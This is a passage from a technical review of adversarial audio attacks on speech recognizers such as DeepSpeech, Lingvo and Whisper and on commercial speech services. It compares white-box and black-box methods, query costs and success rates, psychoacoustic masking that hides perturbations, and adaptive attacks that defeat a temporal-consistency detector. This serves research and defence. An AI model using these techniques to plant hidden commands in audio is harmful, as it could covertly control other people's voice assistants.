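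The attack also works on recordings that contain no speech. Carlini and Wagner started from five-second clips of classical music and reached target sentences from Common Voice with a mean distortion of −20 dB, though they used 20,000 steps instead of the 5,000 they used for speech. In an example on their project page, DeepSpeech transcribes nothing from the original clip of a Bach cello suite, but transcribes the altered clip as "speech can be embedded in music".

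Silence was the easiest target. With distortion below −45 dB, they could make DeepSpeech return nothing for any phrase. Setting the empty text as the target was enough, but they did slightly better by accepting either a blank or a space in every frame:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_i\max\Big(\max_{s\notin\{\text{blank},\,\text{space}\}}y^i_s-\max_{s\in\{\text{blank},\,\text{space}\}}y^i_s,\;0\Big)$$

The paper also prints this formula with the sign reversed. The corrected loss reaches zero when a blank or a space has the highest score, or ties for it, in every frame.

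Longer recordings were easier to turn into a given target, perhaps partly because speech is easy to silence. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that is already close to the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create sounds that weren't there.

### How much a longer target costs

Each extra character in the target raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB on average, or roughly 1.2% in amplitude, and multiplies the number of possible texts by about 27. Ten more characters therefore raise the perturbation's peak by about 12%, while the number of possible texts grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴. The distortion grows with the number of characters the attacker has to produce rather than in proportion to the number of texts the recognizer could have output.

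The results at 50 characters per second allow a rough check. At that rate, a four-second clip has 200 characters. If an ordinary target has about 50, the other 150 should add 15 dB. Adding this to the result for the CTC loss gives a prediction of −16 dB, and adding it to the result for the fixed alignment gives −23 dB. The measured −18 dB lies between them, so the added distortion seems to stay roughly proportional to the number of added characters, even at the maximum length.

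Distortion also increased with target length in a more recent experiment, though perhaps not at the same rate. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, used the CTC attack on DeepSpeech with one recording from each of 109 speakers and 16 targets, from "yes" to sentences of more than 100 characters. They measured distortion by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation, so a higher value means a quieter perturbation. The mean SNR for each target ranged from about 40 dB down to about 15 dB, the value for two targets with over 100 characters.

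The paper's results table covers all 109 speakers for "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", but only 95 for "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" and 47 for a sentence of 123 characters. The paper doesn't say whether the attack failed for the missing speakers. Some clips may have been too short for the longest sentence, which needs about 2.5 seconds of audio. Length alone can't explain the missing speakers for the jocks sentence, which needs less than a second and is shorter than the fox sentence. If those attacks failed, the jocks sentence's unusual words and letter combinations may have been the reason.

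A version of the attack also works on newer recognizers. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) tested it on seven, some of which use CTC and some of which output one token at a time. On each, between 97 and 100 of 100 attacks produced the exact target, with average distortions from −31 to −54 dB. Every target had the same number of tokens as the original transcript, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of length.

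These results show that a huge output space does not prevent targeted attacks. A standard training loss and many small steps were enough against DeepSpeech, so the difficulty that Cisse and colleagues met came from their method or their recognizer. Carlini and Wagner say in their slides that the only change an image attack needs is the addition of the CTC loss, though they also list several practical details that matter. However, all of this evidence comes from attackers with full access to the model.

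### Where audio may still differ

Carlini and Wagner found one apparent difference between audio and images. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, could produce a wrong transcript but not one the attacker had chosen. The CTC loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off well short of success. They attribute this to the preprocessing and the many repeated steps of the recurrent network, which make the output a strongly nonlinear function of the input.

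This is weaker evidence of a difference between sequence decoders and fixed-label classifiers than it seems, because the same method had also rarely made ImageNet classifiers output a chosen label, and those classifiers have no decoder or recurrent network.

Carlini and Wagner's quietest attacks were also fragile, since random noise too faint to change the transcript of a normal recording could destroy the adversarial one. They could make the attack survive such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, and survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder. None of the adversarial recordings in the paper worked after being played through a speaker and recorded again. Image attacks that stop right at the boundary between two labels are fragile for a similar reason, so this weakness is not specific to attacks on text output.

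### Comparing part of the recording with the whole

Defenders can also check a transcript in a way they can't check a single label, because the beginning of the transcript should correspond to the beginning of the recording. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector based on this. The detector transcribes the first part of the recording separately and compares the result with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. A large mismatch suggests an attack.

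Yang and colleagues give these examples, in which the detector uses the first half of the recording:

| Recording | Full transcript | First half transcribed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Short target | hey google | he is |
| Medium target | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate |
| Long target | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer |

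When the recordings are cut in half, the original's transcript has one wrong letter at the cut, while the adversarial transcripts no longer match the target text. This is probably because DeepSpeech processes audio in both directions, so its scores for the first half also depend on the second. The attacker optimized the perturbation on the whole recording. Removing half of it changes the scores, and a perturbation that only narrowly produced the target text stops working. Ordinary speech is less sensitive to the cut because the first half contains the actual sounds of the first few words.

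This check has no direct counterpart for an image classifier. The classifier still assigns one label to half a picture of a cat, and that label may change just because the cat's head is missing. Yang and colleagues didn't try the check on a classifier for one-second spoken commands, since a single word has too little structure over time.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording shows a larger mismatch than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the split at the halfway point and the mismatch measured by WER, the AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. The best AUC was 0.969, using CER and the first four-fifths of the recording. The check also detected every example from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs.

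Pizarro and colleagues later found similar values on their seven recognizers, which cover four languages. The average AUC was 0.953 with clean speech as the normal recordings and 0.933 with noisy speech. With the threshold set to keep false alarms rare, the check classified 86.7% of recordings correctly and raised false alarms on about 3% of normal ones. Half of the recordings were adversarial, so it still missed roughly one attack in four.

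It did much worse on untargeted attacks, with average AUCs between 0.55 and 0.78 for three attack methods. The attack with the lowest AUC changed relatively few words, which leaves less of a mismatch to detect.

All of these figures are for attackers who ignored the check. Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about it. When the attacker knew where the defender would split the recording, detection fell almost to chance. When both sides chose their splits at random, the AUC stayed at about 0.87, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the randomized check was robust.

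The re-test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* contradicted that conclusion. Informed attacks reached the target and passed the randomized check every time, while the median peak of the perturbation rose by only about 1 dB. By Carlini and Wagner's estimate, making the target ten characters longer would have raised it by about as much.

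## DeepSpeech without gradients and a single-word classifier

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech needs the gradient of the loss. An attacker who can only run the recognizer can instead try small changes to the audio, keep the ones that help, and repeat. In 2018, one team used this kind of search on a classifier of single spoken words and reached the attacker's target in 87% of cases. Another team adapted it to DeepSpeech and reached the target in 35%. The two experiments differ in much more than the output, so the gap between these rates doesn't show how much harder a sequence decoder is to attack.

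### A genetic algorithm against ten words

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small convolutional network that recognizes spoken commands. They used one-second clips, each containing one of ten words, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". The network labels about 90% of clips correctly and returns a probability for every label. The attacker sees these probabilities but not the network's parameters. This is score-based black-box access.

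Alzantot et al. avoided gradients partly because they believed there was no efficient way to compute them through the audio preprocessing. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through the preprocessing in a paper from the same month.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Here, each candidate is a copy of the recording with random noise added, and its fitness is the probability that the network gives to the target word. To make the next generation, the algorithm picks pairs of parents at random, favouring the fitter ones. Crossover mixes two parents into a child, and mutation occasionally adds fresh noise. The attack succeeds when the network gives the best candidate the target label, and fails if this hasn't happened after 500 generations. Noise goes only into the lowest 8 bits of each 16-bit audio sample, so no sample changes by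 more than about 0.8% of the largest possible value.

Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each word and tried to get every clip classified as each of the other nine words, for a total of 4,500 attacks. Of these, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds on one graphics card. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. The paper limits the number of generations but doesn't state the population size, so it gives no query total.

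In a listening study, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful adversarial clips. They chose the original word for 89% of the clips, the attacker's word for 0.6% and another label for 9.4%. The 9.4% is hard to interpret because the paper has no figures for unaltered clips, some of which may have been unclear from the start. Listeners weren't asked whether they noticed the noise.

### The same search on DeepSpeech

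In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues kept the genetic algorithm but needed a new fitness score, because DeepSpeech doesn't return a probability for each possible sentence. They used the negative CTC loss of the target text, which can rank two candidates even when DeepSpeech transcribes both as the same wrong text.

Computing it requires the network's scores for every symbol in every frame. The paper describes the attack as black-box, but many commercial speech services return only the transcript.

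In slides for a talk on the work, Kamsetty, Taori and colleagues give a population size of 100, with the ten best candidates serving as parents. Each child takes about half of its audio samples from one parent and the rest from the other. Mutation then adds high-pass-filtered noise to each sample with probability p. The filter removes noise below 7 kHz, and audio sampled at 16 kHz contains no frequencies above 8 kHz, so the added noise lies between 7 and 8 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

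The mutation rate p also changes during the search:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}+\frac{\beta}{|\text{current score}-\text{previous score}|}$$

When the score hardly changes, the fraction becomes large and the mutation rate rises. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.001 and the current rate is 1%. The rate stays at 1% if the score changes by 1, but jumps to about 11% if the score changes by only 0.01. The extra noise can get a stuck search moving again, because several mutations can accumulate before selection removes them. The formula divides by zero if the score doesn't change at all, so a working program needs an upper limit.

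The slides show this search turning a recording of "and you know it" into "hello world". The recognizer's output first shrinks from "and he nowit" to "d he now" and "e now", then grows through "elorld" and "heloworld" to the target. Kamsetty and colleagues describe this as first making the input similar to silence and then building up the target. This pattern fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that silence is the easiest target for DeepSpeech.

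### Why a full gradient costs 80,000 queries

Random changes work well early on, when many different changes would improve the score. Near the target, only a few changes in particular places help, so the algorithm switches to estimating gradients once the output is within two edits of the target, as "heloworld" is.

It does this by changing one audio sample by a small amount h and measuring how the CTC loss g responds:

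$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{g(x+h\,e_i)-g(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a signal that is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. A full estimate takes one query per sample, so five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second requires 80,000 queries for each small step. The 5,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner allowed would take 400 million queries. With white-box access, a single backward pass gives the whole gradient.

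Taori and colleagues instead estimate the gradient at 100 randomly chosen audio samples in each generation, or one in 800 of the samples in a five-second clip. Both phases then use about 100 queries per generation, so a full run of 3,000 generations uses about 300,000. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the price of that many queries to Google's speech service at about $1,200. Kamsetty and colleagues also mention the cost of queries in their slides as a problem for future work.

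The figure of 80,000 comes from the length of the recording, not the decoder. An image classifier for 224 by 224 colour images has 150,528 input values, so a full estimate would take almost twice as many queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes an approach for image classifiers that needs fewer queries because it estimates only the sign of each part of the gradient. If an attacker could guess all the signs and learn how many were wrong, they would need on the order of n / log₂(n + 1) queries for n input values, or about 4,900 for a five-second clip. Real models don't give this kind of feedback, so the practical version of the attack uses differences in the loss.

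### How often the attack reached its target

Taori and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had done. For each clip, they chose a target of two different words at random from the 1,000 most common in English, which allows 999,000 possible targets. The output matched the target exactly for 22% of the clips within 1,000 generations and for 35% within 3,000. They also report a text similarity of 89.25% and an audio similarity of 94.6%, but neither is a success rate.

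The mean edit distance between the final output and the target was 2.3 characters. This includes the successful attacks, whose distance is zero, so the 65 failures averaged about 3.5 edits, or about a third of a target made up of two five-letter words and a space. Taori and colleagues suggest that a longer search would turn more of these failures into successes but add more noise. Progress was already slowing, though, with 22 successes in the first 1,000 generations and only 13 in the next 2,000.

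They also replaced DeepSpeech's usual beam search, which keeps 500 partial outputs, with greedy decoding. As in the two-frame example, the CTC score can then improve while the greedy output stays the same. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the 35 successful recordings would still produce the target with beam search.

### Comparing 100%, 35% and 87%

Taori and colleagues compare their result with the white-box attack on DeepSpeech and the attack on single words. The table below follows theirs and adds a last row for the attacker's access.

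| | White-box, DeepSpeech | Black-box, DeepSpeech | Black-box, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 100% | 35% | 87% |
| Similarity score | 99.9% | 94.6% | 89% |
| Similarity measure | cross-correlation | cross-correlation | listening study |
| Loss | CTC | CTC | softmax |
| Dataset | Common Voice | Common Voice | Speech Commands |
| Target | one sentence | two words | one word |
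| Access | gradients | scores for every frame | probability of every label |

Both attacks on DeepSpeech use the same recognizer, dataset and loss. The sequence output therefore can't explain why the success rate fell from 100% in the white-box attack to 35% in the black-box attack, especially since the white-box attacker had longer targets. It more likely fell because the black-box attacker had to search without gradients.

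The two black-box attacks have much less in common. A one-second command has 16,000 samples, a fifth as many as a five-second sentence. The command classifier is a small convolutional network, while DeepSpeech is a large recurrent one. The search on DeepSpeech ran for up to six times as many generations, and the paper on that attack doesn't mention a fixed limit on the noise. The similarity scores don't correct for these differences, because one compares waveforms and the other is the share of clips that listeners labelled correctly.

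Taori and colleagues attribute their lower success rate to the millions of possible outputs, but counting only exact matches could produce much of the gap by itself. If an attack gets each character of an 11-character target right with probability 0.91, independently, it gets the whole target right only about 35% of the time, even though its success rate per character is higher than the 87% for single words. The real errors were not independent, because a mean edit distance of 2.3 implies more wrong characters than in this example, concentrated in fewer clips.

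A better-controlled experiment would use DeepSpeech for both tasks. To turn it into a classifier, a researcher could compute the CTC probability of each of ten fixed phrases and return the most probable one. The same search could then attack this classifier and the ordinary recognizer, with the same recordings, noise limit and number of queries. Neither paper does this, so the 52-point gap doesn't show how much difficulty the decoder adds.

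### Using the text as the score

Khare and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, call the search by Taori and colleagues a "grey-box attack at best", because it needs the network's scores. Their own evolutionary search needs only the final text. It judges each candidate by how far its audio features are from the original's and by the edit distance between its transcript and the target. The search favours candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on both measures, so the attacker doesn't have to decide how to weigh added noise against transcript errors.

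Edit distance is a coarser guide than the CTC score, but when the attacker sees only the final answer, it gives more information than a classifier's label does, which can make the search easier. If the target is "hello world", the output "heloworld" is clearly closer than "and he nowit", whereas an attacker targeting the label "stop" learns little when the output changes from "left" to "right".

Khare and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech and Kaldi, another open-source recognizer, on 100 Common Voice clips, with an initial population of 100 and at most 50 generations. They don't report how often the output matched the target exactly. Of the three targeted examples in the paper, only "a cat" is an exact match. The other two produced "all of these shapes" instead of "all of these", and "I love" instead of "I love you".

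The paper labels its error figures as word error rates, but they make sense only as average numbers of wrong words. For DeepSpeech, the table gives an average of 1.5 or 2.14 words between the output and the target, depending on the version of the algorithm, while the text gives 1.0. The increase of up to 980% reported in the abstract is for untargeted attacks, which raised the average number of wrong words from 0.5 to 5.4.

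Khare and colleagues also ran the method of Taori and colleagues on the same clips and targets. On average, its output was still 5.0 words from the target, and the original texts had been only five or six words away. Khare and colleagues don't say how many generations they allowed. If it was 50, the comparison is unfair, because the method needed 1,000 generations to reach 22% success.

### Starting from the target

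An attacker who sees only the final text can also work in the opposite direction. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, start with synthesized speech of the target command, which the recognizer already transcribes correctly. Their attack, Occam, then moves this audio towards a harmless recording for as long as the transcript stays the same:

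$$L(x^*)=\begin{cases}D(x^*,x) & \text{if the output is the target}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

D is the distance between the adversarial audio x* and the harmless recording x. The first 15 queries find a point between the two where the transcript is about to change. After that, the algorithm tries random steps and keeps those that bring the audio closer to x without changing the transcript. It also learns which directions have worked and takes larger steps along them. Because a recording has so many samples, the algorithm divides them into groups and works on one group at a time.

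Occam reached its target in all ten attempts on each of the five commercial speech services. The method guarantees this 100% success rate, because the search starts from a success and never accepts a failure. Zheng and colleagues started five other decision-based attacks in the same way, and these also scored 100%, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the more useful result. Occam's SNR averaged 14.37 dB, which means the recording had about 27 times the energy of the noise. The best of the other five averaged 8.53 dB.

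Zheng and colleagues used the same algorithm on services that recognize speakers. Speaker identification picks one person from a list (ten people here), and speaker verification accepts or rejects a claimed identity. Both are fixed-label classification tasks, and the algorithm is the same, so this is a closer comparison than the one between 35% and 87%.

| Service | Output | Queries | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
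| Google | text | 10,000 | 15.33 dB |
| Microsoft | text | 30,000 | 10.74 dB |
| Alibaba | text | 30,000 | 17.84 dB |
| Tencent | text | 30,000 | 16.70 dB |
| iFlytek | text | 30,000 | 11.22 dB |
| Microsoft | one of ten speakers | 10,000 | 14.31 dB |
| Microsoft | accept or reject | 10,000 | 13.25 dB |
| Jingdong | accept or reject | 10,000 | 13.78 dB |

With 10,000 queries, the attack on Google's transcripts was slightly quieter than any of the attacks on speaker recognition. The attacks on Microsoft's and iFlytek's text services were the noisiest, despite using three times as many queries. The services and recordings differ, so small differences mean little, but the table does not clearly show that text output is harder to attack. One reason is that the attacker starts from audio that already produces the target output, then uses each query only to check whether the output is still the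 target, which can be a sentence or a name.

The noise was often noticeable. In a listening test, 37 volunteers heard talking in 14% of the trials with Occam's recordings for Alibaba and 37% of those for iFlytek. After two plays, they recognized more than half of the command in 6% of the Alibaba trials and 21% of the iFlytek trials. The audio contained the attacker's command from the beginning, and some of it remained.

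Zheng and colleagues also repeated the attack by Taori and colleagues on DeepSpeech. It succeeded in only 3 of 30 attempts, with a limit of 200,000 queries for speech recordings and 100,000 for songs. The target phrases included commands such as "turn on the airplane mode", which is much longer than two random words. Selective gradient estimation, a later attack that also reads the network's scores, succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts, although Zheng and colleagues quote a 98% success rate for it elsewhere in their paper. When the score-based attacks succeeded, they were about 6 dB quieter than Occam.

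### Any wrong transcript

Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries. Occam changed the transcript on every service with 200 queries, at an SNR between 29 and 40 dB.

Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, attack a speech recognizer using only its final transcript. They pick a direction in which to change the audio and measure how far they can go before the transcript changes, first in coarse steps and then by repeatedly halving the interval. This distance varies smoothly with the direction. They train a small neural network to predict it from the measurements, then use gradient descent on that network to find new directions to test. The method could also be used against a classifier, because the attacker only has to know whether the output has changed.

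The attack targeted a transformer recognizer with beam search, so it didn't depend on greedy decoding. After 5,000 queries, the perturbation's peak averaged 29 dB below the recording's. At the loudest noise limit tested, about 100 queries were enough. However, an attack counted as successful if the transcript had one wrong word.

*PhantomSound* (2023) reports that an attacker who estimates gradients from a model's final answers typically uses 5,000 queries to make one adversarial example. Most of these queries go into estimating the gradient, and earlier methods used each estimate for only one small step. *PhantomSound* uses fewer queries by reusing each estimate until the audio no longer meets the attacker's goal.

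### Query counts and success rates since 2024

Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of queries for a targeted attack to about 35 per recording, but their attack produces garbled speech instead of hiding a command in an ordinary recording. It also starts with synthesized speech of the command. It then changes the speech synthesizer's internal representation of the text until people can no longer understand the speech but the recognizer still transcribes it as the command. The attacker has full access to the synthesizer and can compute gradients there, so they query the recognizer only to check the transcript.

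They tested ten commands and two sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. Success averaged 91% over the seven settings in their table and 96% with the best settings. They made ten recordings for each command and picked the best, so each command probably took closer to 350 queries than 35. With a single query per recording, success fell to about a third.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, still lists Occam among the black-box attacks on speech recognition. It also lists the attack from *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), which uses substitute models instead of queries.

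In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) attacked the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper with access to only the final text. They gave up on chosen targets, which they called impractical because transcripts have an open vocabulary and no fixed length. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for an attacker who can start with the target and accept some noise.

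The GATAS attack changes how a speech synthesizer pronounces each sound in a sentence. It changed the transcript for 98% of 100 sentences, with an average of 5,067 queries. The same search applied to the waveform reached 99% with 7,039 queries, but ten listeners rated its audio quality at 1.24 out of 5, compared with 4.81 for GATAS. A white-box attack reached 100% with 200 queries. GATAS may have changed what people heard. In one example, "hikes" became "Heiks". Listeners rated how clear and coherent the speech was but didn't write down the words, so the study can't show that every changed transcript was a recognizer error.

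Recent figures for commercial speaker recognition are harder to get. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), which describes a score-based attack on such systems, reports that Microsoft and Amazon had restricted access to their services by early 2025. The researchers asked two smaller companies for permission to test but didn't get it, so they used publicly available models instead.

A fixed-label classifier can still be difficult to attack within strict limits. *MixedTruth* (2026) tests a classifier that detects synthetic speech and synthetic background sound against an attacker who sees only the label. With 100 queries, the attack reached the chosen label for nearly every recording, but only 0.13% of the results met all the conditions for a valid attack, which include preserving the spoken content and the speaker's identity. That share rose to 9.75% with 5,000 queries.

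GATAS succeeded 98% of the time against a sequence decoder, using about as many queries as the attack on the classifier. This makes the classifier look like the harder target, the reverse of the 2018 comparison. But any changed transcript could count as a success for GATAS, while the other attack had to make the classifier output a chosen label and pass several checks on the audio.

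## Lingvo and Whisper, which write one token at a time

DeepSpeech computes its scores for every audio frame before the decoder picks any letters. Google's Lingvo and OpenAI's Whisper are autoregressive, so each token they write depends on the audio and the tokens already written. An attacker with white-box access can still make either model output a chosen sentence. The loss for this attack is simpler than the CTC loss because it doesn't sum over alignments.

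### The loss for each token

Write the target as tokens t₁ to tₙ, where tₙ is the end token. The attacker minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

$$\ell(x+\delta,t)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Pr(t_i\mid x+\delta,\;t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The attacker computes the term for token i by feeding the decoder the target's earlier tokens, regardless of what the decoder would have output. Suppose the target is "call home" and the recognizer still outputs "good morning". The second term measures how likely "home" is after "call", even though the decoder hasn't output "call". Every target token therefore contributes to the gradient from the first step of the attack.

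The loss is computed by feeding the decoder target text that it may never write itself, but a greedy decoder will write that text if every target token, including the end token, is the most probable one at its step. At the first step, the decoder has written nothing, so it computes the same probabilities as the attacker did and writes t₁. If it has written the first i − 1 target tokens, its text is identical to what the attacker fed in, so the probabilities are again the same and it writes tᵢ. By induction, it writes the whole target and stops at the end token.

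The condition is also almost necessary. If some target token is not the most probable, the decoder outputs a different token at the first such position. The output can then match the target only if different tokens spell the same text, for example "evil" in two pieces instead of one.

Carlini and Wagner's fixed-alignment attack on DeepSpeech had to meet a condition in every frame. For attacks on Lingvo and Whisper, the number of conditions depends only on the length of the target, however long the recording is.

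### Why beam search may return something else

The induction fails for beam search, which compares whole texts. Suppose the target is "A C", and in both texts below the end token follows the second token with probability 1.

| Text | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| B D | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

A is a more probable first token than B, and C is the most probable token after A, so greedy decoding returns the target, "A C". A beam search of width two keeps A and B after the first step and returns "B D". The target's probability is below one half, so the guarantee for targets with probability above one half doesn't apply.

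If the attacker raises the probability of A to 0.7 and leaves the second step alone, the products become 0.35 and 0.27, and beam search returns the target too. Before this change, the target's token was already the most probable at every step, but another text, which doesn't appear in the loss, had a higher product. The attacks on Lingvo and Whisper deal with this by running the recognizer during the attack's search and checking the text it returns.

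### Full sentences on Lingvo

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Lingvo's recognizer with white-box access. The recognizer's encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, and its decoder uses attention weights to determine how much each part of the audio counts towards the next token.

The attack on Lingvo used 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different transcript from the same test set as its target. In one example, a sentence about a woman's "proper duties" became one that begins "old will is a fine fellow". All 1,000 attacks produced the target exactly. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake, although its word error rate on them was 4.47%. It produced the targets more reliably than the correct transcripts because the attacker adjusts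 each recording until the output matches the target.

When Qin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's older method on 100 of these recordings, it also reached the target every time. So moving from CTC to an autoregressive decoder made no visible difference to the success rate. However, the targets were all about as long as the original transcripts. Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into a twenty-word sentence, so they did not test very fast targets like those Carlini and Wagner tried on DeepSpeech.

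### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

Most of the paper is about making the perturbation harder to hear. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect known as auditory masking. For each short window of the recording, Qin and colleagues compute a masking threshold θₓ(k), the level below which the speech should hide any added sound at frequency k. They then penalize the perturbation only where it rises above that threshold:

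$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\;0\}$$

Here $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency k, and K is the number of frequencies. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 43 dB adds 3 to the sum, and one of 35 dB adds nothing. The perturbation can therefore be fairly strong where the speech is loud. The attacker minimizes the cross-entropy plus α times this penalty.

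Minimizing the recognition loss and the masking penalty together from the start was difficult, because a large perturbation is hard to bring below the masking threshold. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. The first lasts 1,000 steps and ignores masking. It limits the largest change to any audio sample and lowers that limit by at least 20% whenever a check finds that the recognizer outputs the target. The second stage lasts 4,000 steps and replaces the limit with the masking penalty, whose weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the program raises α by 20% if the attack still works, and every 50 steps it lowers α by 20% if the attack fails.

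Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online and excluded three who failed control questions. The listeners compared the original recordings with adversarial versions made by each method.

| | Original | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Judged identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Original picked as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |

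The difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant, so a listener who hears only the adversarial recording has little reason for suspicion. But "imperceptible" is a slight exaggeration, because listeners who heard both versions picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The masking penalty depends only on the sound. An attacker could use it unchanged against a classifier of single spoken words, so the reduction in audibility does not come from the transcript being a sequence.

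### Simulated rooms

Simulated room echoes reduced the success rate of these recordings to 0%, both for the masked attacks and for Carlini and Wagner's method.

Qin and colleagues trained the attack on many simulated rooms so that it would still work when played through a speaker. A simulator computes the echoes from the room's size and the positions of the speaker and microphone. The attacker knows the range of possible rooms but not the exact one. At each step, the program picks a random room from this range, adds its echoes to the adversarial recording and computes the gradient of the cross-entropy. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss across rooms. The last stage also allows a louder perturbation and counts an attack as successful only if it works in ten random rooms.

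In 100 new simulated rooms, the output matched the target exactly in 63% of cases, and in 65% with a slightly higher noise limit. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the ordinary recordings perfectly in those rooms. With the masking penalty added, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. That figure may be too high, because 19% of the recordings stopped working reliably during this step and it seems to exclude them. Counting them as failures would give about 40%.

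The noise also became obvious. Among the recordings made to be played in a room, listeners heard it in all of those without masking and 83% of those with masking. Qin and colleagues point out that image attacks also need over 16 times as much distortion to survive being photographed. The need for larger changes outside the computer is therefore another difficulty that attacks on classifiers share.

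They did not get their attacks to work fully through a real loudspeaker. Untargeted attacks are easier there because the attacker does not control which wrong words appear. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played 100 adversarial English recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recognizer's word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for ordinary speech played the same way.

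### Three decoders behind the same kind of encoder

DeepSpeech and Lingvo differ in almost everything besides their decoders, so the attacks on them can't show which decoder is easier to fool. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*. They trained three recognizers with the same encoder design, training data and vocabulary of about 1,000 word pieces. The first has a CTC decoder. The second, LAS, writes tokens with attention, as Lingvo's recognizer does. The third, RNN-T, uses the tokens it has already written, as LAS does, but moves through the audio frame by frame.

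The attack is universal, so one perturbation has to work on every recording. Lu and colleagues made four-second perturbations and either added them to the speech or put them before it. The table gives the share of 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings for which the output matched the target exactly.

| Perturbation | Target | LAS | RNN-T | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the speech | empty text | 99.4% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
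| Added to the speech | "thank you" | 98.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Before the speech | empty text | 99.5% | 41.2% | 1.3% |
| Before the speech | "thank you" | 99.9% | 35.7% | 0% |

All three recognizers choose from the same word pieces, so the number of possible texts can't explain these differences. Lu and colleagues attribute them to the attention in LAS. In the example they plot, the decoder attends only to the beginning of the recording, where the perturbation is, then writes the target and the end token. A CTC or RNN-T decoder must process every frame, including those the perturbation doesn't cover. RNN-T also writes one token at a time, so doing that is not enough to make a recognizer this vulnerable.

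LAS was sensitive to the start of a recording even without an attack. Adding four seconds of silence before the speech raised its WER from 4.9% to 11.9%, while the CTC recognizer's stayed at 3.6%.

The ranking may not hold for attacks on single recordings, where an attacker can optimize a separate perturbation for each recording and cover all of its frames. Carlini and Wagner did this against a CTC recognizer and succeeded 100% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not try to hide the noise, and their added perturbations for RNN-T and CTC peaked about 6 dB above the speech.

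Longer targets were much harder, even against LAS. With the perturbation placed before the speech, the attack produced "to be or not to be" on 67% of the recordings, but adding "that is the question" cut this to 1.6%. A 30-word sentence (approximately) about Sisyphus never worked. Rare words also seemed to be harder, as "carpe diem" did slightly worse than "thank you". One perturbation had to produce the whole sentence on thousands of recordings, a much stricter requirement than Qin and colleagues set.

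### Whisper's first token

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, which made it unusually reliable on noisy and unfamiliar recordings (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether Whisper also resists deliberate attacks in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

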